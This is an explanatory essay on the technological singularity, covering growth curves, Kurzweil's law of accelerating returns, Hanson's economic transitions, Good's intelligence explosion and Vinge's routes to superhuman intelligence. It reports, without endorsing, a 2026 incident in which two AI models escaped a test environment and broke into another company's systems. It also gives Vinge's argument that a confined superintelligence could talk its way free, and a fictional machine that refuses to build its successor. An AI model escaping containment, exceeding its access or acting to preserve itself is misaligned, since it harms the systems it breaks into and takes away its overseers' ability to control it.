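# The technological singularity as a feedback loop in technology, and whether it requires genuinely intelligent machines

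## What the word "singularity" refers to, and three senses of "intelligent machine"

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point after which technology changes so fast, or comes from minds so much more capable than human ones, that people can no longer predict or control what happens. The name comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity grows without limit. The mathematician and science fiction author Vernor Vinge applied it to machine intelligence in the 1980s and again in a widely read 1993 essay. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized it further in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Writers on the subject mostly agree that a singularity would transform human life, but they disagree about whether it requires a machine more intelligent than people and, if it does, what "intelligent" would mean.

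*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and the founders of the payments company Stripe all said in 2026 that the singularity had begun. By December, however, Altman was saying only that it was near, according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026). Others think the idea is fanciful or confused. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term in Cerf's interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026). The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) argues that machines and people cannot be ranked on a single scale, so it makes no sense to ask when one will pass the other.

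Much of this debate is about what the word "singularity" means. Kahn uses it for the point at which artificial intelligence (AI) drives technological change faster than humans can keep up. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes it as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution, and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes it as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Riemer and Peter's definition is stricter than these, because it requires the machine to improve itself repeatedly and also to exceed human intelligence.

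An incident from July 2026 shows why the choice matters. During a security test, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman declared the singularity a few days later. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, said in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such an escape would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that people had given them. Riemer and Peter object that the models learned nothing from the break-in and so did not improve themselves. Someone who defines the singularity only by the pace of change could accept both objections and still think it is under way.

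### Feedback loops and the shapes of growth

A feedback loop is a process whose output speeds up the process itself. Toolmakers with better machine tools can cut more precise parts, which they use to build even better machine tools. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), AI research counts as such a loop if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. The loop can run through human researchers, AI programs, automated tests and computers together, and no single program has to rewrite itself. AI doing a growing share of the work does not prove that a loop is running.

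Getting better at a task is different from getting better at improving, a distinction that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. For example, Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes how the program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, within a learning framework that people had designed and that stayed the same throughout. AlphaZero became a far stronger player without becoming any better at designing chess programs.

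Even a real feedback loop may be slow. A savings account is a simple example, since the interest is added to the balance and then earns interest itself. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), the computer scientist Ed Felten calculates that at 1% a year the balance doubles in about 70 years. It doubles again in the next 70, whatever the starting amount. This is exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate, a fixed doubling time, and no date at which the total becomes infinite. It also has no special year in which the curve "takes off", because the apparent bend in its graph moves when the graph is redrawn on a different scale.

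Felten argues that exponential growth is common. Computing stands out for how fast it grows. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles every 18 months, capacity grows about 60% a year. Over fifty years, that is about 33 doublings, or roughly a ten-billion-fold increase.

Suppose instead that the bank pays interest continuously and doubles the interest rate every time the balance doubles. The first doubling takes about 70 years, the next 35, and the one after that 17.5. The total never exceeds about 140 years, however many doublings are included, so the balance grows past every finite amount before that date. Growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking toward zero in this way is hyperbolic, and it is the only one of these curves that contains a singularity in the mathematician's sense. No bank could keep to this policy until the end, and a hyperbolic formula that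 fits the past is likewise bound to fail before the date at which it reaches infinity.

Felten sees no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity in machine intelligence, and adds that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting under the Princeton CITP post, thought the second claim mistaken. Human population once grew by about 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, and growth at a rising rate is faster than exponential. Christiano granted that the rate cannot rise forever. On his view, the useful question is whether growth could still reach 10% or 100% a year, since most people would call a large enough jump a singularity. That seems right, because an economy that doubled every year would break with all human experience even if nothing in it became infinite.

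An S-curve begins like an exponential, then slows as it nears some limit and flattens out. Bacteria in a dish follow this pattern, multiplying quickly until food runs short. Another of Felten's readers, Kevin Kenny, observed that many natural processes that look exponential are really S-curves, and that the early part of the curve is almost no help in predicting where the slowdown will come. In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, republished in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin writes that no exponential trend can continue indefinitely, though people had already predicted the end of Moore's law many times. A claim that technology is accelerating also has to specify what it measures. Quiggin asks which technology is meant, and notes that the review copy took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a steamship would have needed a century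 earlier, at a time when anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes.

### Three schools of thought

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had helped to found, Yudkowsky sorted the competing ideas of the singularity into three schools. Each school has a modest core claim and a bolder, strong claim.

The accelerating change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from what they have seen in their own lives. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when future inventions, including AI, will arrive.

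Yudkowsky names the event horizon school after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing, and assigns it to Vinge. Human brains have produced all progress so far. Once technology improves on human intelligence, whether through AI or through links between brains and computers, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong version makes that future absolutely unpredictable: to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, one has to play as well as Deep Blue. (A weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will win, which suggests that "absolutely" goes too far.)

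The intelligence explosion school starts from the premise that intelligence produces technology. If technology can also raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. In the strong version of the argument, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and this rapidly produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones.

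Yudkowsky writes that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This is impossible under the strong event horizon claim, because the forecaster would have to outguess a superior mind. The curve would also be wrong if the strong intelligence explosion claim is true, since progress would speed up once the thinking ran on transistors instead of neurons. These two claims are also hard to reconcile with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because someone who thinks the future is absolutely unpredictable cannot consistently predict a rapid increase in intelligence.

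The three ideas also differ in what they require. Accelerating change requires a feedback loop but not superhuman intelligence, since ordinary people with steadily better tools would be enough. The event horizon could come from a single superhuman intelligence that never improved itself, so it doesn't require a loop. An intelligence explosion requires both, and Riemer and Peter use this definition when they deny that the singularity has arrived. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong points out that people with computer-augmented brains or altered genes, not only computers, might start an intelligence explosion.

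In practice, writers blend these ideas. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* treats the singularity as an end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement (improvement that raises the capacity to improve) as the mechanism. This ordering is clear and useful, but it fits only the intelligence-explosion sense of "singularity". Someone who defines the singularity as acceleration itself need not assume recursive self-improvement.

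### Capability, understanding and sentience

Two of the three schools depend on a comparison between human and machine intelligence, but "intelligent" is as ambiguous as "singularity". It can refer to what a system can do, whether it understands what it is doing, or whether it feels anything.

Capability depends only on how well a machine performs, regardless of what happens inside it. For example, AlphaZero's games are enough to show that it plays chess better than the engineers who built it.

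Understanding is a grasp of what one's words or actions mean. Someone who reads no Hungarian can copy out a Hungarian contract perfectly without knowing who owes what to whom. Some philosophers hold that no performance, however good, can show that this grasp is present. Klainerman, a mathematician, raises a related worry about proofs. A machine may prove a conjecture by working through a huge number of cases, yet give little insight into why it is true. Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois later used the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain when such formulas exist, and it was his theory that transformed algebra. But Klainerman's worry is about what a proof gives its readers. A machine might produce a proof as illuminating as Galois's theory, and it would still be an open question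 whether the machine understood it.

Sentience is the capacity for felt experience, such as pain or pleasure. A mouse is very probably sentient but cannot play chess, so sentience does not require much capability. People disagree about whether great capability brings sentience. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, says that AIs do not feel or suffer. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects that many researchers will soon regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness. Both men work for companies that build highly capable systems, and neither disputes what those systems can do.

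One example shows how the three senses differ. Riemer and Peter accept that current AI can explain a diagnosis, with apparent empathy, better than nearly any person. Its skill at explaining is a capability. Whether it knows what an illness is would be a question about understanding, and whether it feels any concern for the patient is one about sentience. Riemer and Peter argue that people confuse the three because AI systems talk like humans, an effect they call "anthropomorphic seduction".

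A commenter on the Princeton CITP post accused Felten of similarly conflating machine intelligence with machine sentience. The commenter wrote that machine intelligence already handles finance, search and deliveries under human oversight, while machine sentience is a philosophical debate. Felten replied that throughout the series he would define intelligence by behavior, leaving aside a system's inner workings and whether it has subjective experience. He was agnostic about whether intelligent behavior requires consciousness and did not think the answer affected his analysis.

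He is right on questions about growth. If a machine designs better chips, the next machine runs on better chips, whether or not either machine feels anything. If behavior of that quality does require consciousness, a sufficiently capable machine would be conscious. That would matter a great deal morally, but the growth curve would be the same. Felten's definition does not answer Riemer and Peter's complaint that there is no ladder of intelligence, because a machine can be far ahead of people at some tasks and hopeless at others that a child can do. Good's argument avoids part of that difficulty because his loop is driven by the design of machines, where a machine's work can be compared with a person's.

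### Four views

Separating these senses makes it easier to distinguish four views of the singularity. One, the accelerating-change definition, holds that accelerating technological change is itself the singularity. It requires only that machines help to make better technology. A stricter, intelligence-based definition reserves the word for the moment when something more intelligent than humans takes over driving progress. "Intelligent" here usually means capable.

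Another view is that people working with machines have already started the singularity. It relies on the accelerating-change definition and includes humans in the feedback loop, since their tools make them more capable. In Altman's version, the transformation is gradual and begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal. The view is hard to test because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, each new capability could count as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

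The remaining view concerns minds more than growth. Its holders maintain that better tools are not evidence of machine sentience, however quickly the tools improve. They can accept either definition of the singularity, and even agree that it has begun, while still denying that the machines are sentient.

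## First view: accelerating technological change is itself the singularity

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician and one of the founders of modern computing, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled one of their conversations, about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

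Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines. Von Neumann had good reason to bring them up, since in his last years he was working on a theory of automata and had taken a strong interest in the nervous system. But Ulam was paraphrasing him, and the sentence is too short to settle what von Neumann expected. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, quotes it as von Neumann's own words, omits the phrase about human life, and takes the acceleration to be exponential, although Ulam does not specify a curve.

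Von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* gives a better idea of what worried him. The "accelerating industrial revolution", he writes, continued from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth because it always had more territory to expand into. When it ran out of room, technology could still advance, but the world had lost a margin of safety. This danger comes from the power of technology relative to the size of the planet, and it would exist even if no machine could think.

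The accelerating-change definition likewise judges a singularity by what happens to human life. Kurzweil defines it as a future period in which technological change is so fast, and its effects so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* points out that this is vaguer than earlier definitions, which referred to the arrival of machine superintelligence. The vagueness has the advantage of leaving the cause open. If work, medicine and war changed so quickly that nobody could plan for the next decade, people would face the same upheaval whether it came from one superhuman mind or from millions of engineers with good tools.

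### How computers help to make faster computers

Computer chip design is a clear example of the feedback loop behind this view. Kurzweil recounts in a talk on the website Edge that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers and wire. By the early 2000s, designers set some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

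The loop has four steps. Engineers describe what a new chip should do. Software running on existing computers turns the description into a detailed circuit and checks that it will work. A factory makes the chip, which goes into the next generation of computers. Those computers run the design software faster, so engineers can try more designs in the same time, and the next chip can be better still. People take part at every step, and the software does not need to understand what a chip is for.

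AI models have recently taken over some of the engineers' work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had redesigned some of the basic arithmetic circuits in Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI, according to the Chinese news report *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (凤凰网, 2026). One new multiplier takes up about 15% less area and finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. The changes shrank the unit that works on lists of numbers by about 13% and the unit that works on grids by about 10%. OpenAI's models also improved parts of a leading AMD graphics chip by up to 14% on a combined measure of power use, performance and area. OpenAI says this took less than five months, whereas such progress usually takes about a year.

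Here AI models are improving the kind of hardware that later models will run on. But a 13% smaller circuit is a single gain. The loop would speed up only if the better chips led to further improvements that were larger or came sooner.

Kurzweil puts the loop into equations in "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", an appendix to his book. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow at the same constant percentage rate, like money in a savings account.

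Kurzweil then adds a second loop. As computers become more cost-effective, people spend more on developing them, so these resources also grow exponentially and the percentage growth rate itself rises. If spending doubled every ten years, for example, growth of 10% a year would become 20% after one decade and 40% after two. He calls this double exponential growth. It fits his finding that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the end.

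Even double exponential growth stays finite at every date. Kurzweil also considers equations of the form dW/dt = Wᵃ, where W is knowledge, which reach infinity at a finite date whenever a is greater than 1. The growth rate then rises by a fixed factor each time knowledge doubles. With a = 2, the growth rate also doubles, as in the imaginary bank account. He rejects such equations because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the data so far fit a double exponential.

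None of these equations has a term for intelligence, so the knowledge could accumulate entirely in the heads and notebooks of human engineers. The equations do assume that a given amount of computing power always yields the same amount of new knowledge. That is doubtful, since research productivity may fall as the easy discoveries run out.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that chips are one case of a much more general pattern. Any evolutionary process speeds up, he says, because it uses the methods it developed at one stage to create the next. He includes biological evolution and treats technology as its continuation. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, but the major animal body plans appeared within tens of millions of years and *Homo sapiens* within hundreds of thousands. Early technologies such as fire and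 the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000, a fundamental change in technology took a century or two, and by 2000 only a few years.

Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic is roughly right. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is nearly 15,000 years, and if each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, the total is just over 20,000. But the calculation works only if progress can be added up, and Kurzweil has no unit of progress that covers both the wheel and the World Wide Web.

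The law's most important claim is that when one technology stalls, a different one takes over. Kurzweil calls each method a paradigm and agrees that none can improve forever. Each provides exponential growth until it exhausts its potential. To people who expect every exponential trend to flatten into an S-curve, he replies that individual technologies do flatten, but their successors keep the overall trend going.

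Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. The trend continues through five kinds of hardware, from mechanical calculators to electrical relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then radios already used transistors, and the computer industry switched to them. Kurzweil argues that such replacements are to be expected because the pressure to find a new method increases once people see that the current one is nearing its end.

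Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional molecular circuits would come next. Updated versions of his chart continue the trend with graphics processors, which carry out many calculations at once. These are still integrated circuits, so growth continued without the change in technology he had forecast.

Progress has not continued this way in every field. A reader commenting on *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* gives the example of transport, where decades of very rapid progress were followed by about four decades with little. Pressure to find a successor does not guarantee that one exists. Kurzweil himself later wrote that forecasters have to check that suitable new paradigms are available before extending a trend. That is sensible advice, but it means each takeover by a new paradigm has to be established separately, so "law" is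 too strong a word.

### Whether it has already happened

If rapid change is enough for a singularity, there may have been one already. The economist Robin Hanson thinks there have been at least two. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he uses "singularity" to mean "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" and looks for such departures in economic history.

During some two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million, doubling roughly every 250,000 years. About 10,000 years ago, some people began to farm, and the farming population doubled every 900 years. After the Industrial Revolution, the doubling time of world output fell to about 15 years. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. Each transition also took much less time than the economy had previously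 taken to double.

These jumps are the best historical evidence for the first view, because no superhuman intelligence caused them. But Hanson finds long periods of steady exponential growth with sudden changes between them, which does not support Kurzweil's smooth acceleration. Even fire, writing and computers did not change the growth rate of their era, and the figures for 1950 to 2003 show little acceleration.

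AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that the choice between these two histories affects forecasts. If history consists of separate growth modes, growth may stay slower than a continuously accelerating curve would suggest until a new and possibly much faster mode begins. (Other researchers have fitted a single hyperbolic curve to the long record of population.) A third jump of the same size as the last two would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's article gives a week to a month, which is faster than its own figures imply. He was also less confident than the article's opening suggests. He explained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that his last draft said only that such a break "may" come, whereas in the published version he says he expects it.

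In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi goes further and identifies the singularity with the industrial revolution, which he says was over by the end of 1918. His post lists six features that people expect of a singularity and marks each one "check". He offers little evidence that the industrial revolution had these features, and the case is stronger for some than for others.

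The first item on the list is technology that grows exponentially but cannot be predicted far in advance. Hanson's figures support the claim of exponential growth. The claim of unpredictability is plausible, although Shalizi cites no failed forecasts. It also conflicts with Kurzweil's version of the singularity, in which the regularity of the curve makes forecasting possible.

Shalizi's strongest claim is that the period transformed human life in a profoundly disorienting way. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who takes up his argument, writes that even in the oldest professions, work today follows a rhythm that our ancestors would hardly recognize. The science fiction writer Terry Bisson writes that his mother grew up in western Kentucky, thirty miles from the nearest city, which her family visited once a year on an overnight steamboat. In middle age she flew to New York in three hours.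 These examples support Shalizi's claim better than they support his end date of 1918. Ordinary people did not travel by air until well after that, and DeLong writes that the nineteenth century opened up the possibilities, while the patterns of modern life were set between 1870 and 2010.

Another item is the "annihilation" of the old constraints of space and time. This is a fair description for communication, since the telegraph could send a message across a continent faster than any traveler. It also holds up surprisingly well for freight. Quiggin's long wait for Kurzweil's book suggests that the great change in shipping speed was indeed over by 1918.

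The industrial revolution fits the "fusion of humanity and machines" criterion least well. Factory workers had to keep pace with machines, and city dwellers came to depend on them, but nobody's thinking merged with a machine, which is what Kurzweil means by fusion. The industrial revolution meets this criterion only if dependence counts as fusion.

Shalizi gives markets and bureaucracies as examples of vast, inhuman systems for processing information and exercising control. Market prices combine information from millions of buyers and sellers without anyone directing the result. But people do the thinking inside these systems, and Shalizi grants that the systems are not intelligent in the way that people experience intelligence. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a singularity needs a superior mind, but not for the first view, which does not require an intelligent machine.

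The last item is these systems' implacable drive to expand. Markets and modern states certainly spread across much of the world in the nineteenth century. Whether their drive to expand was implacable is harder to test, and Shalizi settles reluctantly for "drive" because he thinks "purpose" would make the systems sound too much like people.

Someone could accept most of the list and still deny that it describes a singularity. A post in The New Atlantis argues that a singularity that can happen without people noticing cannot be the one its believers hope for. That may be true of believers who expect a sudden deliverance, but Ulam's sentence did not describe one. Great changes can also be hard to recognize while living through them. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly gives the example of language, which must have developed so gradually that its first speakers never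 noticed a break.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, raises the more substantial objection that no past transition was a strict singularity, because people eventually found norms and institutions to govern each one. But Ulam's test was whether human affairs could continue as people knew them, and a society can regain control without returning to its old way of life. For example, the bureaucracies that helped govern industrial society were part of the change.

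### Why Kurzweil still needs machine intelligence

Kurzweil does not mention intelligent machines in his short definition of the singularity, but he reserves the word for a time when machine intelligence far exceeds human brainpower. He expects this around 2045, and in his appendix he projects that machine intelligence will surpass biological intelligence by a factor of billions before 2050. By this standard, neither farming nor the steam engine would count as a singularity, however much they changed human life.

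His reason follows from the law. If fundamental changes in technology keep coming faster, they must eventually come too fast for unaided people to follow, let alone produce. Critics have taken this as proof that the acceleration will stop. Kurzweil replies that machines will take over the thinking, which will let the trend continue. He imagines a thousand scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and work a thousand times faster, so that one calendar year is like a millennium to them. They would use some of that time to make themselves even more intelligent.

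The book also includes an imaginary conversation in which Charles Darwin says that in 2004 human designers still guide the machines that help design other machines. Once machines reach the human level, he says, that "closes the loop". Kurzweil thus uses accelerating change to explain how the singularity arrives, and something close to the ideas of Good and Vinge to explain what happens there. He differs from them in emphasis, since he expects people to merge with their machines and regards the resulting civilization as still human.

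A supporter of the first view does not have to go as far as Kurzweil. Technology could transform human life irreversibly well before it surpassed the human brain, as Hanson's two transitions suggest. But if the acceleration is supposed to continue indefinitely, Kurzweil's argument is hard to avoid, because human thought would eventually be the slowest part of the loop.

### Whether the acceleration is anything more than growth

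Kurzweil's best-known picture of acceleration, a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line.

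Kelly objects that a chart of this kind always puts the singularity at the date the chart is drawn. Suppose that milestones occurred 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. Each gap is half the time then remaining until the present. If the pattern continues, infinitely many milestones have to fit in before today, because the chart measures time backward from today. Kelly writes that the same chart drawn in 1800 would have shown a singularity in 1800. The blogger Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present. When Drum extended it to 2005, it implied that world-changing inventions should be arriving about once a week.

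Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, calls this extension "utterly invalid". He argues that a forecaster can extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear, and that the milestone chart was meant only to show that change has accelerated. He is right about the axes, but then the chart cannot show that anything is approaching, despite its title.

Kelly also points out that on an ordinary graph, an exponential curve looks nearly vertical wherever it ends. Kurzweil agrees that the curve is smooth and has no special point, but argues that size matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million took the same three doublings and changed the world. This is a good answer, but it makes the singularity depend on a threshold that matters to people,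 which someone has to choose, rather than on the curve itself. Kurzweil's threshold is the power of the human brain, so his singularity still depends on a comparison with human intelligence.

The chart also depends on which milestones its author chooses. For example, Kurzweil counts the telephone, electricity and radio as one event but gives the computer and the personal computer separate entries. To show that his choices do not matter, he plots fifteen lists of key events, including ones from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. All of them show the same acceleration, as do the 28 clusters into which the physicist Theodore Modis grouped overlapping events from thirteen lists.

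The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from Kurzweil's personal taste, even though two of the fifteen lists are Modis's own. But all the compilers may still share a bias. People know far more about recent events than distant ones, so they may divide the last century into many milestones and compress a whole millennium into one or two. Modis doubts that a singularity is coming. Measurements that don't rely on such lists are mixed: Kurzweil's figures for computing show acceleration, but Hanson's for the world economy after 1950 do not.

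Some critics accept that technology is growing exponentially but deny that this deserves a special name. In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tim Tyler agrees with Kurzweil that technological change will transform human life irreversibly, but replies that it already has and probably will again several times. "That's not a 'singularity' - that's growth", he writes. He also doesn't think that the event horizon, Kurzweil's preferred metaphor, marks a particular date. Some things are unpredictable a few seconds ahead and others are predictable for billions of years, so forecasting doesn't break down at any single moment.

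Tyler's complaint works well against a smooth curve, and Kurzweil concedes that the singularity is not a discrete event. The complaint works less well against Hanson's jumps. When an economy that used to double every 900 years starts to double every 15, its growth rate has risen sixtyfold. It seems reasonable to call a break of that size a singularity, even though nothing becomes infinite.

By the same standard, the steady growth of the late twentieth century was not a singularity, despite its impressive computers. Hanson argues that another jump would need an innovation that affected the whole economy at once. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly make factories cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of the US economy when he wrote. Wages, by contrast, account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he thinks the most likely cause is machines that can do most mental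 work as well as people. Manufacturers could produce these machines much faster than parents and schools can raise human workers, and the machines would not have to be more intelligent than the people they replaced.

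## Second view: the singularity begins with greater-than-human intelligence

Hanson's next jump would need only machines that do most work about as well as people. Under the intelligence-based definition, acceleration counts as a singularity only when something more intelligent than people is driving it. This definition comes mainly from Good's argument and Vinge's 1993 essay. The philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt Good's argument with explicit premises so that critics could see which premise they were rejecting.

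### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, calls a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity "ultraintelligent". His argument takes up a single sentence of the paper and splits into four steps:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
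4. Its successors can design better machines still, and this "intelligence explosion" leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument depends on his claim that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed everyone at chess, poetry and law but had no talent for engineering would change the world, but it could not produce a better successor, so no intelligence explosion would follow. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines of its own kind would be enough to start one. Good requires superiority at every intellectual activity, but his argument needs only superiority at this kind of design.

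Chalmers closes a small gap between designing better machines than people can and designing a machine better than oneself. He points out that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. If that machine can design a better one than people can, it can therefore design one better than itself.

A larger gap in Good's argument is that better machines also require factories, materials and experiments, which intelligence does not directly supply. Good writes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, without asking whether each new design would improve on the last by enough to keep the sequence going.

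Good did answer some other objections. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought this overlooked the intelligence explosion. He guessed that if a machine of ordinary intelligence were possible, one that cost twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

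Good was far too optimistic about dates. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed 1978, and in the later paper he thought the machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. He expected it so soon because, as the 1962 essay explains, he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would cost many times more, but one equal to the baby Newton only a little more than that. People could then educate the machine, explain its own construction to it and ask it for a larger and more economical design. Good's argument is about what would follow from an ultraintelligent machine, whenever one is built, so the missed dates do not count against it.

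Good called this machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. To be more specific, he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it could come about:

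- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. This requires a machine mind.
- A large computer network "wakes up" together with its users as a superhuman entity. People supply part of the thinking, so no computer in the network needs a mind of its own.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent. The mind is a human one with better equipment.
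- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect. This requires no machine mind at all.

Someone could therefore accept Vinge's definition and expect a singularity, yet still think that no computer will ever have a mind. Vinge thought that augmented intelligence was very likely an easier route than AI alone. His network route is the hardest to define. A large company already solves problems that none of its employees could solve alone, and Vinge does not explain how to tell whether such a group has woken up or only become more effective.

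Vinge bases his case for a sudden change on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tries out each variation in the real world. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine what would happen if they did something. Vinge expects a similar leap once there are minds that can run such simulations much faster. Those minds could also create still more intelligent ones in still less time, which is Good's loop.

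Speed alone may not be enough, however. Vinge calls a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity". He doubts that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind as well as a faster one. He finds it hard to describe, but thinks it the better guide to what a singularity would bring.

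Vinge is also less hopeful than Good about control. He writes that a machine of the sort Good describes would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argues that locking it up would not work for long, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than their captors would have years of subjective time to devise useful advice that would also set them free.

### Why faster change would not be enough for Vinge

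Vinge agrees with the first view that technology is accelerating. He calls this acceleration the central feature of the twentieth century and quotes Ulam's recollection of von Neumann. But he thinks von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considers superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he writes, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

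This view is partly a prediction. Vinge expects that if no superior mind appears, chips will become too complicated for people or their software to design. Computer hardware would then stop improving, beginning in the early 2000s, though people would still have very powerful machines. This period would probably seem like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent had already predicted a similar future, and acknowledged that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his forecast.

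So far the prediction has not come true. The computing power that a dollar buys kept rising after the early 2000s, and engineers handed more of the design work to software, but no greater-than-human intelligence emerged. Hanson's two transitions are also a problem for Vinge's view, since neither needed a superior mind. Both points suggest that acceleration can go a long way before it needs such a mind, and Vinge offers no measure of how far. Human designers may still be unable to keep up forever, which is why Kurzweil, who starts from acceleration, also ends by bringing in machine intelligence.

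Vinge allows that the singularity may never happen, and the doubts he takes most seriously are about whether machines can have minds. He cites what he calls the widely respected arguments against "machine sapience" by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle. Penrose argues that human thinking depends on physical processes that no computation can reproduce. Searle argues that running a program is not enough to make a machine understand anything. If either is right, Vinge writes, we might never see a singularity, because nothing would wake up and the runaway would not start.

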